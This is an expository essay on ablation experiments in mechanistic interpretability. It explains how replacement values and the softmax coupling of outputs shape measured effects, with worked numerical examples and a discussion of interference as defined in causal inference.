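# Interference between outputs in ablation experiments on neural networks

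## What does an ablation experiment measure?

In an ablation experiment, researchers disable one part of a neural network, run the network again, and compare the new output with the original. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numbers in a network, and nobody decides in advance what each part will do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. If a network answers correctly but stops doing so when one part is disabled, the natural conclusion is that the part helped produce the answer.

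That conclusion may well be right, but the measurement alone doesn't establish it. A network that chooses among many possible answers gives each a probability. These probabilities must add up to one, so a part that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others.

### One pass through a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives one version of a much-studied test sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, continues it with "John". This task is called indirect object identification.

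The computation starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Every layer then adds further vectors to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after the last layer, L, as a sum:

h_L = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer L)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a weight for each token up to the current one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, multiplies the average by a matrix, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of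 its twelve layers, and one or more of them must move information about the name "John" from the start of the sentence to its end.

A final normalisation layer then rescales the total to a standard size, so the weight of each contribution depends on everything else in the sum. A matrix turns the rescaled vector into logits, one unnormalised score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, giving token k with logit z_k the probability exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). A transformer that classifies images ends the same way, with classes in place of tokens.

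Ablating a head removes its term from the sum that makes up the residual stream. This also changes the terms that later layers add, because those layers take the altered sum as input, and some of them may compensate for the loss. The final output reflects both the removal and these later changes.

To remove a single head's contribution, an ablation must also be applied before the layer's shared output matrix mixes the heads' results. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, when the slice contains some output from every head. Huang compared this with zeroing the slice before the mixing, for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a simple copying task. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

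### The replacement value

Later layers need some vector as input, so nobody can simply take a component out. Something has to stand in its place.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated network's predictions closest to the intact network's, on average over a task. They search for this constant by gradient descent. Activation patching uses the component's activation on an input the researcher chooses deliberately, usually a prompt that differs from the original in one respect. Researchers use these terms differently. Barez and colleagues count zero and mean replacement as activation patching, while *Mechanistic Interpretability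 of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists swapping activations between two inputs as a kind of ablation.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a head affects only the logit contrast between the two names, John's logit minus Mary's, and nothing later in the network responds to the head. It adds 4 to the contrast when the right answer is John and subtracts 2 when the right answer is Mary. Each name is the right answer in half of the reference prompts, so the head contributes 1 on average. It contributes 4 on the sentence about the apple.

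| Method | Contribution put in place of 4 | Change in the contrast (ablated minus intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | −3 |
| Resample ablation | 4 or −2, equally often | 0 or −6, on average −3 |
| Optimal ablation | the least harmful constant; 1 if harm means squared error | −3 |
| Activation patching from a prompt whose answer is Mary | −2 | −6 |

Every row is a correct result for the same head on the same prompt, but the results differ because each comes from a different comparison. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both (1 and 3 in the example), while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling gives the head an ordinary activation from another prompt. Patching from a chosen prompt measures how much of the difference between two particular prompts passes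 through the head.

The effect of ablating an attention head is not a defined quantity until the experimenter specifies the value that replaces the head's output. This replacement value is therefore part of the estimand, the exact quantity that the experiment is meant to measure.

In real networks the gaps between methods are large. Li and Janson measured how far ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small moved the predictions on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts misleading information, as when the replacement makes later layers treat the prompt like a different one. No constant contains information about the prompt,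 so the extra damage under zero ablation cannot come from deletion. This argument seems sound, but the optimal constant does not suit every question, because if later layers rely on a head for a large fixed output, the constant can supply that output and make the head look unimportant.

Rankings of components can also change with the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well rankings from single ablations pick out known backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rankings scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), however, the first layer's MLP was the top-ranked group of components for factual recall in GPT-2 small under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping, and only the size of the effect changed. A researcher who has tried only one replacement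 value has therefore not shown that the ranking would hold with another.

Zero is the hardest ablation value to justify as neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of prompts on which a unit takes different values. If the values are 4 and 6, replacing them with the mean over a balanced reference set puts the unit at 5, while replacing them with zero puts it far below both.

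An ablation may put a network in a state it would never reach on its own, even when the replacement values are realistic. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and a new activation combines the first coordinate of one natural point with the second coordinate of another. The new activation can lie outside the disc, as far as r√2 from the centre. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers do not respond to the difference. In other cases the new state activates pathways that ordinary inputs do not, and the measured effect then includes the network's reaction to the intervention itself.

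Activation patching can be done in two directions. A researcher can run the original prompt and insert an activation from the altered one (noising), or run the altered prompt and insert an activation from the original (denoising). Suppose the network outputs "John" only if both the head and the rest of the network carry information from the original prompt. Noising the head then removes the answer, but denoising the head alone doesn't restore it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effects measured by the two procedures differ by exactly an interaction, the amount by which the effect of changing two things together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The two procedures ranked heads almost identically on a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in a single word (rank correlation 0.996). On the indirect-object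 task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompt was altered more heavily, the correlation fell to 0.15.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the metric. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) lists the metric, the reference distribution and the replacement value among the choices that studies often leave implicit. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of a set of arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and an ablation could considerably reduce its confidence in the right word without changing which word the model ranked first. The log-probability of the right answer registers changes in both cases.

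### Two outcomes, both observable

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, describes experiments in terms of potential outcomes. A patient has one outcome with a drug and another without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Only one of the two can ever be observed, which is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised trials get around it only by comparing averages between groups. The same problem can arise in machine learning. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) studies the effect of training settings, where observing each alternative outcome would require training another network, so most go unobserved for lack of computing power.

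With an ablation the problem disappears. Take one prompt x and one head h. Let Y_k(x) be output k of the intact network, for example the logit of "John", and let Y_k(x; h ← a) be the same output when the value a replaces the head's activation. The researcher can run both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks in this respect with weather, brains and economies: in a network one can measure and manipulate every small variable exactly. The total effect of the ablation on output k, counting every route from the head to that output, is a subtraction:

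TE_k(x) = Y_k(x; h ← a) − Y_k(x)

A negative value means that the ablation lowered the output. The researcher observes the effect rather than estimating it, with no control group and no confounding factors to adjust for.

Statistics is needed again when the claim covers more than the tested prompts. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying prompts, then ablated them one at a time on the other half. The log-probability of the right word fell by 0.412 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Each prompt's effect is exact, so the interval reflects only which 100 prompts happened to be in the second half. Resample ablation adds another source of chance because the replacement is drawn at random.

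In causal inference, a quantity is identified if the available observations, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) describes an effect as identified when it can be expressed uniquely in terms of the distribution of the observed data. Identification comes before estimation because, if two values fit the observations equally well, a larger sample will not show which is correct. In a drug study based on hospital records, most of the argument is about whether the assumptions hold, but identifying the total effect of an ablation requires almost no assumptions.

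According to *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a causal claim in the potential-outcomes framework requires the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Part of SUTVA is the no-interference assumption, under which the treatment of one unit does not affect the outcome of another. Vaccination violates this assumption because one person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated, so "the outcome if vaccinated" has no single value. SUTVA also requires that the treatment come in only one version, and "ablated" does not specify a single version unless the replacement value is stated.

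The assumption of no interference is easy to accept between prompts, because ablating a head while the network processes one sentence does not affect a separate run on another. It is less clear whether the assumption holds within a run, where a single ablation affects tens of thousands of outputs at once and their probabilities must sum to one.

### From an effect to a claim about a head

After the subtraction, researchers usually go on to say that the head supports, promotes or is responsible for the answer "John". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that ablating a circuit (a set of connected components) establishes "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation" but does not yet single out where the behaviour comes from. Huang likewise ranks an intervention effect as a weaker claim than a specific causal contribution,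 which is in turn weaker than a mechanistic role.

Papers often move from an ablation result to a stronger claim without arguing for the step. Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims need. Eight of the ten relied, fully or partly, on some measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, instead of stating those assumptions. Ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common this omission is, and a follow-up on thirty more used little beyond titles and abstracts. Still, the sample includes some of the best-known work in the field.

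One way to claim more than an ablation experiment measured is to assume that a component's effect would stay the same if another component changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that moves a logit contrast by 0.5 would still do so after a change in an earlier head. Patching one place at a time cannot in general answer that. When they directly tested one well-known pair of connected heads, the effect carried over almost unchanged, which is reassuring about that pair.

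Measuring the effect on a single output poses a more basic difficulty, which arises even if no other component reacts to the ablation. Suppose "John" and "Mary" are the only possible answers and John's logit is one higher than Mary's, which gives "John" a probability of 0.73. Ablating a head makes the two logits equal, and the probability drops to 0.50. The head may have been raising John's logit by one, or it may have been lowering Mary's logit by one without affecting John's. The total effect on the probability of "John" is −0.23 in both cases, but the head acts on John's logit only in the first.

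## Why does ablating a component change outputs it does not act on?

A component acts on an output if ablating it changes that output's logit. In the example of the two names, the probability of "John" fell by 0.23 whether the head acted on John's logit or on Mary's. This happens because the softmax divides by a sum that depends on every logit, so changing one logit changes the probabilities of all outputs, including those whose own logits stay the same.

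### How the softmax couples outputs

Write S for the sum of the exponentiated logits, so that p_k = exp(z_k) / S and log p_k = z_k − log S. If each logit changes by a small amount dz_m, then log S changes by Σ_m p_m dz_m, which is the average of the logit changes weighted by the probabilities. A small change in log p_k equals dp_k / p_k, so

dp_k = p_k (dz_k − Σ_m p_m dz_m)

The first term in the brackets is the change in output k's own logit. The second is the weighted average over all outputs, including k. An output gains probability only if the change in its logit is greater than this average. *ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives this rule in much the same words for a classifier made of explicit equations. The rule holds for any model that ends in a softmax.

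Softmax computes each output's probability by dividing its exponentiated logit by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all outputs. If an ablation lowers some logits and raises none, that sum shrinks, so each output whose own logit did not change gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had.

Statisticians also use the softmax to model people's choices. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows that when one option's score falls and the other scores stay fixed, the probabilities of the other options all grow by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them does not change. In a standard example, commuters can drive, take a blue bus or take an identical red bus. If the red bus disappears, the softmax predicts that some of its riders will drive, even though one would expect them to take the blue bus. Similarly, if an ablation lowers only the logit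 for "John" in a language model, the probability that "John" loses goes to every other token in proportion to its existing share, whether or not that token is a name. Any other pattern of gains means that the ablation changed other logits too.

The rule for dp_k is a derivative, and an ablation is usually not a small change. An exact version uses the log-odds of an output, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else:

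log(p_k / (1 − p_k)) = z_k − R_k, where R_k = log Σ_{m≠k} exp(z_m)

R_k is the rival log-sum: exponentiate the logits of all the other outputs, add them up, and take the logarithm. For an ablation of any size, then,

change in the log-odds of k = change in z_k − change in R_k

The change in z_k is the ablation's effect on the output itself. The change in R_k causes spillover, the part of an effect on one output that comes through changes in other outputs.

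The rival log-sum works like a soft maximum. Two rivals with logits of 5 and 0 give 5.007, barely more than the larger logit. Logits of 1 and 0 give 1.313, because the weaker rival contributes more when the two are close. Many weak rivals can also add up to a large value, as when fifty thousand tokens with a logit of 0 give 10.8. The probability of a language model's answer therefore depends on the many unlikely tokens in the vocabulary as well as on the runner-up.

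The same change in log-odds can change probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2 raises an output's probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, from 15% to about 57%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

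For small changes, R_k moves by the average change in the rivals' logits, weighted by each rival's share of their total probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use these weights to correct saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier's answer. For one photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and the similar northern fulmar 0.731. A standard map, computed from the albatross logit alone, marked some pixels as evidence against the albatross. Blurring those pixels should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell to 0.013. Wang and Wang explain that most of the bird's features matter for both classes, but more for the fulmar. When they computed the map from the probability, which also depends on the rivals' logits, blurring the pixels marked as negative raised the albatross's probability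 to 0.835.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a related experiment on nine image classifiers, after correcting an equation and the stated limit on pixel changes in the original paper. Changing pixels along the gradient of the plain logit raised the logit, while using the weighted version raised the probability and the accuracy. Subtracting only the strongest rival's gradient also raised the probability and the accuracy, but subtracting the equally weighted average of all the rivals' gradients had much the same effect as using the plain logit. These results are consistent with the log-sum over rivals mostly following the strongest rival, at least in these networks.

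For large changes, the derivative can predict the wrong direction. Take three classes A, B and C with logits (2, 1, 0), which give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose an ablation raises A's logit by 1 and C's by 3. The weighted average of the changes is 0.665 × 1 + 0.090 × 3 = 0.935, slightly less than 1, so the small-change rule predicts that A's probability rises by about 0.04. But the logits become (3, 1, 3), and A's probability drops to 0.468. The rule fails because it uses C's small initial weight, which grows as C's logit rises. Researchers who use gradients to approximate ablations with less computation should expect errors of this kind if their metric is a probability.

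### Promoters and suppressors

The same three classes show how ablating two different components can have identical effects on the class probabilities. The intact logits are again (2, 1, 0). If the network contains a promoter, which adds 2 only to A's logit, ablating it leaves (0, 1, 0). If the network instead contains a suppressor, which subtracts 2 only from the logits of B and C, ablating it gives (2, 3, 2).

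| | Logit of A | Rival log-sum of A | Log-odds of A | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 1.313 | 0.687 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Promoter of A ablated | 0 | 1.313 | −1.313 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |
| Suppressor of B and C ablated | 2 | 3.313 | −1.313 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |

A's probability falls by 0.453 in both cases. Ablating the promoter lowers A's own logit, which accounts for the whole effect. Ablating the suppressor leaves A's logit unchanged, and the whole effect comes from changes in the logits of B and C. The probabilities of B and C cannot distinguish the two cases either. They also match, because the two sets of ablated logits differ only by a 2 added to every entry, which the softmax cancels.

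Ablating the promoter is also the clearest example of an ablation changing outputs that the component does not act on. B's logit is 1 before and after the ablation, but its probability more than doubles, from 0.245 to 0.576. C's probability rises by the same factor, from 0.090 to 0.212. A researcher who looked only at B's probability might well conclude that the component suppresses B.

Interpretability researchers have long known that a class's probability can rise because its own score rises or because the other classes' scores fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks (2013)* describes a method for generating an image that maximises a classifier's unnormalised score for a chosen class. It uses the score rather than the probability for this reason. Maximising the probability gave less striking images.

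Heimersheim and Nanda call the same problem "inhibition" and list it among the flaws of log-probability as a patching metric. The log-probability of "John" can rise because John's logit rose or because other leading logits fell, and they note that these probably involve different mechanisms. In the three-class example, A's log-probability falls by 1.144 whichever component is ablated. Huang's results on the copying task use log-probability, so they could also have either explanation.

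A metric that includes the rival outputs will detect suppressors, but it may not distinguish them from promoters. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching (2025)* uses four-option multiple-choice questions and measures the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change over all the options, on the grounds that some components support the right answer by lowering the wrong ones. In the three-class example here, this metric is −1.33 for both ablations. The change in A's logit alone is −2 for the promoter and 0 for the suppressor, so it would miss the suppressor.

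Trained language models contain components of both kinds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models (2024)* describes prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as those that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that do not. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models (2026)* measures the share of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of more recent models. In most of its looped models, which run one block of layers several times, these neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once.

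Suppose the right next token is "store" and an opening bracket is the main alternative. Ablating the neuron that suppresses brackets raises the bracket's logit, and "store" loses probability although the neuron does not act on it. This may be common. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also reports that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, and suggests that they fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. The suppressed tokens have substantial probability on those prompts, so spillover from them should be large.

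### When the sign reverses

So far, the ablation has moved A's probability in the direction expected when ablating a component that helps A, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose a component adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's, and that without it the logits of A, B and C would all be 0. With the component intact, the logits are (1, 3, 0) and the probabilities are 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. Ablating it raises A's probability from 0.114 to 0.333, even though the component increased A's logit, both in absolute terms and relative to C's.

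Ablation lowers A's logit by 1, which on its own would reduce A's probability. But A's rival log-sum falls by 2.355, from 3.049 to 0.693, because B's logit no longer exceeds the others. By the exact formula, the log-odds of A therefore change by −1 + 2.355 = +1.355, so A's probability rises. C's probability rises even more, from 0.042 to 0.333, although its own logit does not change.

In this example, the component raises A's logit but lowers A's probability, so whether it works for or against A depends on which quantity is measured. The sign of its effect on the probability also depends on the rest of the network. On an input where the other components have already pushed B's logit down to −6, the intact logits are (1, −3, 0) and the ablated logits are (0, −6, 0). Ablation now lowers A's probability from 0.72 to 0.50, even though the component makes the same contribution to each logit on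 both inputs.

This reversal also occurs in ordinary regression. Rodríguez, in *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, analyzes 1987 data on 1,717 young men who were at school, at work, or at home doing neither. The model compares black and non-black men with the same education and work experience. Relative to school, being black has a coefficient of +0.311 for work and +0.813 for staying at home. Although the work coefficient is positive, the model's average probability of work is about four percentage points lower for black men (0.728 against 0.771), because the coefficient for staying at home is larger. At the average probabilities for non-black men, the weighted average of the coefficients is about 0.375, which exceeds 0.311, so the small-change rule correctly predicts a lower probability of work. The work coefficient is uncertain (its 95% interval includes zero), but that does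 not affect how the probabilities follow from the coefficients.

### Two forced moves in Sudoku

An experiment on a Sudoku-playing transformer comes close to showing the coupling directly. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer network on step-by-step solutions. Each placement is a single token that names a cell and a digit, so there are 81 × 9 = 729 possible placements. The network fills in 97.5% of unseen grids correctly.

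A naked single is an empty cell for which the rules leave only one possible digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the final MLP for neurons that are active when a particular cell is a naked single and inactive otherwise. They found 91, which cover the whole board, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

Before the final MLP runs, the correct digit already has the highest logit of the nine for its cell in 98.77% of cases. Each of these neurons then raises all nine logits by nearly the same amount, so the correct digit keeps its lead within the cell and the whole cell moves ahead of the rest of the board. If ablating one of these neurons makes "9 in row 3, column 5" less probable, that is because the neuron promotes that cell, not because it promotes 9 over the other digits.

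To test the neurons' causal role, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 board positions that each had two naked singles. They mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill, and recorded the effect on both forced moves in the same run.

| Placement | Change in logit (ablated minus intact) | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forced move in the ablated neuron's cell | −11.408 | −0.585 |
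| The other forced move | +0.655 | not tabulated |

Kniazev and Fijalkow had predicted that the other forced move would stay untouched. This is close to correct in logits, where that move changed by 0.66, compared with 11.4 for the targeted move. The prediction could not have held for probabilities. They note that the intact network splits its probability roughly evenly between the two moves, so the loss on one effectively shifts probability to the other. They do not report how much probability the other move gained.

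A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of this gain is spillover. The first move lost 0.585 in probability on average, so it must have started with at least that much, which leaves at most 0.415 for all other moves. Suppose the second move had all 0.415. The rise of 0.66 in its own logit would alone have raised its probability to about 0.58, while the fall of 11.4 in the first move's logit would alone have raised it above 0.999. The calculation treats averages over 1,000 boards as if they described a single board and ignores every other placement, but the gap between the two results is too wide for these simplifications to matter much.

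Kniazev and Fijalkow also report a boost of 3.00, which measures something different from the 11.4. They calculated it from the weights alone, multiplying each neuron's output weights by the scale of the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits. On average this gives +3.00 for the nine placements in the neuron's own cell and about −0.02 for placements elsewhere. The calculation leaves out how active the neuron is on a given board. If 3.00 is the boost per unit of activation, a neuron 3.8 units above its average would account for the drop of 11.4. This is plausible because the search kept only neurons whose activity for a naked single exceeded that in every other state by at least 3, but it is an inference from the published figures. With the same activation, the weights explain only about 0.1 of the 0.66 rise in the other move's logit. The final normalisation layer is the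 obvious candidate for the rest.

The same network also contains suppressors, attention heads in its middle layers that lower the logits of illegal moves (those that would repeat a digit in a row, column or box). When Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three of these heads, the logits of illegal moves in each head's own region rose by between 0.94 and 1.69. How much probability the legal moves lose depends on how much the illegal moves had before the ablation. If the illegal moves had 0.1% in total, raising all their logits by 1.69 would bring them to about 0.5% and hardly affect the legal moves. Suppressing one output noticeably raises another's probability only if the suppressed output would otherwise have substantial probability.

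### Classes that gain accuracy

Older ablation studies of image classifiers usually report accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so in principle the softmax does not affect it, but the outputs still compete because each image gets exactly one label.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Setting that unit's weights and bias to zero reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Zhou and colleagues were responding to an earlier claim that units selective for one class matter little to a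 network. They argued that an overall average hides large damage to a few classes.

The network also did slightly better on a few classes without the unit. Zhou and colleagues found that these classes were unrelated in meaning to what the unit detects. They called them "not meaningful" and did not show them in detail.

Because outputs compete, ablating a unit can be expected to raise accuracy on some classes it does not act on. Suppose the intact network labels some photographs of other places as bedrooms. Ablating the bed unit lowers the bedroom logit, so the second-ranked class moves into first place on some of these photographs. If that class is the correct one, its accuracy rises even if its own logit has not changed. A class can gain in this way only if the intact network mistook some of its photographs for bedrooms or hostels, but the class need not have anything to do with beds.

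Zhou and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and there are at least two alternatives. Each class had only 200 test images, so one photograph changes a class's accuracy by half a percentage point, and a few of the 365 classes could have made small gains because near-ties happened to resolve in their favor. The unit also feeds several later layers, so ablating it may have changed the gaining classes' own logits. The network's original predictions for the newly correct photographs would help to distinguish these explanations. Competition would be the likely explanation if most of those predictions were "bedroom" or "youth hostel", but not if they were spread over unrelated classes.

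Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found larger gains in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Ablating one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer cut overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7%. They also report gains for particular classes in a much larger image classifier. Their explanation is that training sacrifices a few images of one class to get many more of the others right. That may be true, and it is compatible with competition between outputs. The unit could have been raising the logits of other digits on some images of a 5, and removing it would then leave the logit for 5 as the highest.

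The gain could also occur because the network labels more images "5", regardless of the digit shown. A network that answered "5" to every image would score 100% on the fives. After an ablation that reduces the number of correct answers by a quarter, many images of other digits must receive wrong labels, and some of those labels may be "5". A higher score on the fives is evidence of better recognition only if the network does not also label more images of other digits "5".

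## Is this interference in the sense used in causal inference?

An ablation that changes only the logit for "John" also changes the probability of "Mary". Whether this is interference between units depends on what counts as a unit. The units could be the prompts or the outputs, or an experiment could apply the treatment to components and measure the outcomes on outputs.

### Where the concept comes from

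The statistician David Cox defined interference in this sense in 1958. By his definition, as given in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014), there is no interference between units if the observation on one unit does not depend on which treatments the others receive. Interference can occur in farm trials, because a treatment on one plot may affect the plots next to it. Leaving fallow rows between plots sometimes prevents this.

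*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) also credits Cox with the assumption, but credits Donald Rubin with the version most researchers now use. Rubin made it part of SUTVA in 1980, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Assuming no interference leaves each unit with only two potential outcomes. Otherwise, a unit in a group of n may have a different outcome for each of the 2^n ways to treat the group, which is over a million when n = 20.

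Ignoring interference can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment in five cities, offered some families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers to help them move away. Many of the families probably knew each other, so a family that stayed could be worse off because its friends had left. Sobel (2006), in *What do randomized studies of housing mobility demonstrate?*, showed that the usual comparison between families with and without vouchers gives the effect of the vouchers on the families who received them, minus the effect of other people's departures on the families who did not. Suppose the vouchers lower the recipients' welfare by 1 and the departures lower everyone else's by 3. The comparison then gives −1 − (−3) = +2, although everyone is worse off.

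Sobel assumed that families could affect others in their own city but not in other cities. This is partial interference, in which units fall into groups and interference occurs only inside a group.

In all these cases, each unit has its own treatment. Cox's definition refers to the treatments of the other units, so it applies only if those treatments could have been different.

### Prompts as units

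Suppose the units are prompts, the treatment is to ablate a given head or leave it intact, and the outcome is the whole list of output probabilities. Separate runs do not affect each other, so Cox's condition holds. An ablation that makes "John" less likely and "Mary" more likely has had two effects on one unit, which is not interference in Cox's sense. Similarly, a sleeping pill that adds an hour to a patient's sleep in a day must also reduce that patient's waking hours by one.

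*Small Units inside Large Units*, a textbook chapter on experimental design, describes a farm experiment with the same structure. Eighty calves live in eight pens of ten. The experimenters give each of four feeds to two whole pens and weigh every calf. Each feed has 2 replications rather than 20, because the calves in a pen get their feed together. Counting each calf as a replication is a mistake known as false replication. Treating the fifty thousand outputs of one ablated run as fifty thousand observations of the ablation's effect would be the same mistake.

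Calves in the same pen usually have positively correlated weights, but the chapter notes an exception when food is so short that they compete for it. Output probabilities are always constrained in a similar way, because their changes add up to zero in every run. If the changes in all K outputs have equal variance across prompts, the average correlation between pairs is −1/(K − 1), or −0.5 with three outputs.

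In this experiment we cannot ask how a calf's weight depends on the feed of the other calves in its pen, because all ten eat the same thing. The chapter also describes a version that assigns hay to whole pens but cake to individual calves, with five calves in each pen getting each type of cake. Interference is then possible, because a calf's weight could depend on which cake the others ate.

Prompts in a batch can interfere with each other if they share some computation. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, rescales activations during training by the mean and variance of the current batch. If a researcher leaves a network in training mode and ablates a unit on one image, the activations for other images may change too. In ordinary use the layer applies stored averages, so this doesn't happen. Prompts can also interfere in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token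 to a few of their many subnetworks. Some of these models limit how many tokens a subnetwork accepts from a batch, so an ablation on one prompt can change which tokens from another prompt are accepted. Running the prompts one at a time avoids both problems.

### A treatment for each output

Now take the outputs of a single run as the units. An ordinary ablation does not give each output its own treatment, but a researcher can construct one. Run the network intact and then ablated, and call output k's logit z_k in the intact run and z′_k in the ablated run. The component's contribution to that logit is c_k = z_k − z′_k. Let A_k = 1 if the researcher cuts this contribution and A_k = 0 if not. With K outputs, the assignment A = (A_1, …, A_K) gives output k the probability

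p_k(A) = exp(z_k − A_k c_k) / Σ_m exp(z_m − A_m c_m)

The assignment of all zeros gives the intact network, and the assignment of all ones gives the ordinary ablation. The network never produces the mixed assignments, but calculating them takes only arithmetic.

In the earlier example, a component adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's, and the logits of A, B and C would otherwise all be 0. Cutting the component's contribution to C's logit changes nothing, because that contribution is zero.

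| Contributions removed | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 0 | 0.114 |
| To A only | 0, 3, 0 | 0.045 |
| To B only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 |
| To A and B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 |

This is interference by Cox's definition, because A's probability depends on the treatment of B. Cutting the contribution to A's own logit changes A's probability by −0.069 if B keeps its contribution and by −0.243 if B has lost it. These are A's own-treatment effects. Cutting only B's contribution raises A's probability by 0.462. The ordinary ablation cuts both contributions and raises A's probability by 0.219. As with the housing vouchers, the measured number combines two effects and has the opposite sign to A's own-treatment effect.

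The ordinary ablation raises output C's probability even though it removes no contribution to C. Epidemiologists measure effects of this kind on people who receive no treatment. VanderWeele and colleagues describe a British campaign that vaccinated about 75% of children and adolescents against meningitis C. Among those who remained unvaccinated, the yearly rate of disease fell from 4.08 to 1.36 per 100,000. This was a comparison of two periods, not a randomised trial, but the unvaccinated could have benefited from the vaccine only through other people.

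Interference between outputs depends on the scale of measurement, whereas no change of scale would stop one person from infecting another. In log-odds, A's own-treatment effect is −1 whatever happens to B, because A's rival log-sum does not contain A's logit. Cutting B's contribution still affects A by changing that log-sum. If the outcome is the logit itself, this spillover also disappears, because A_k changes only logit k.

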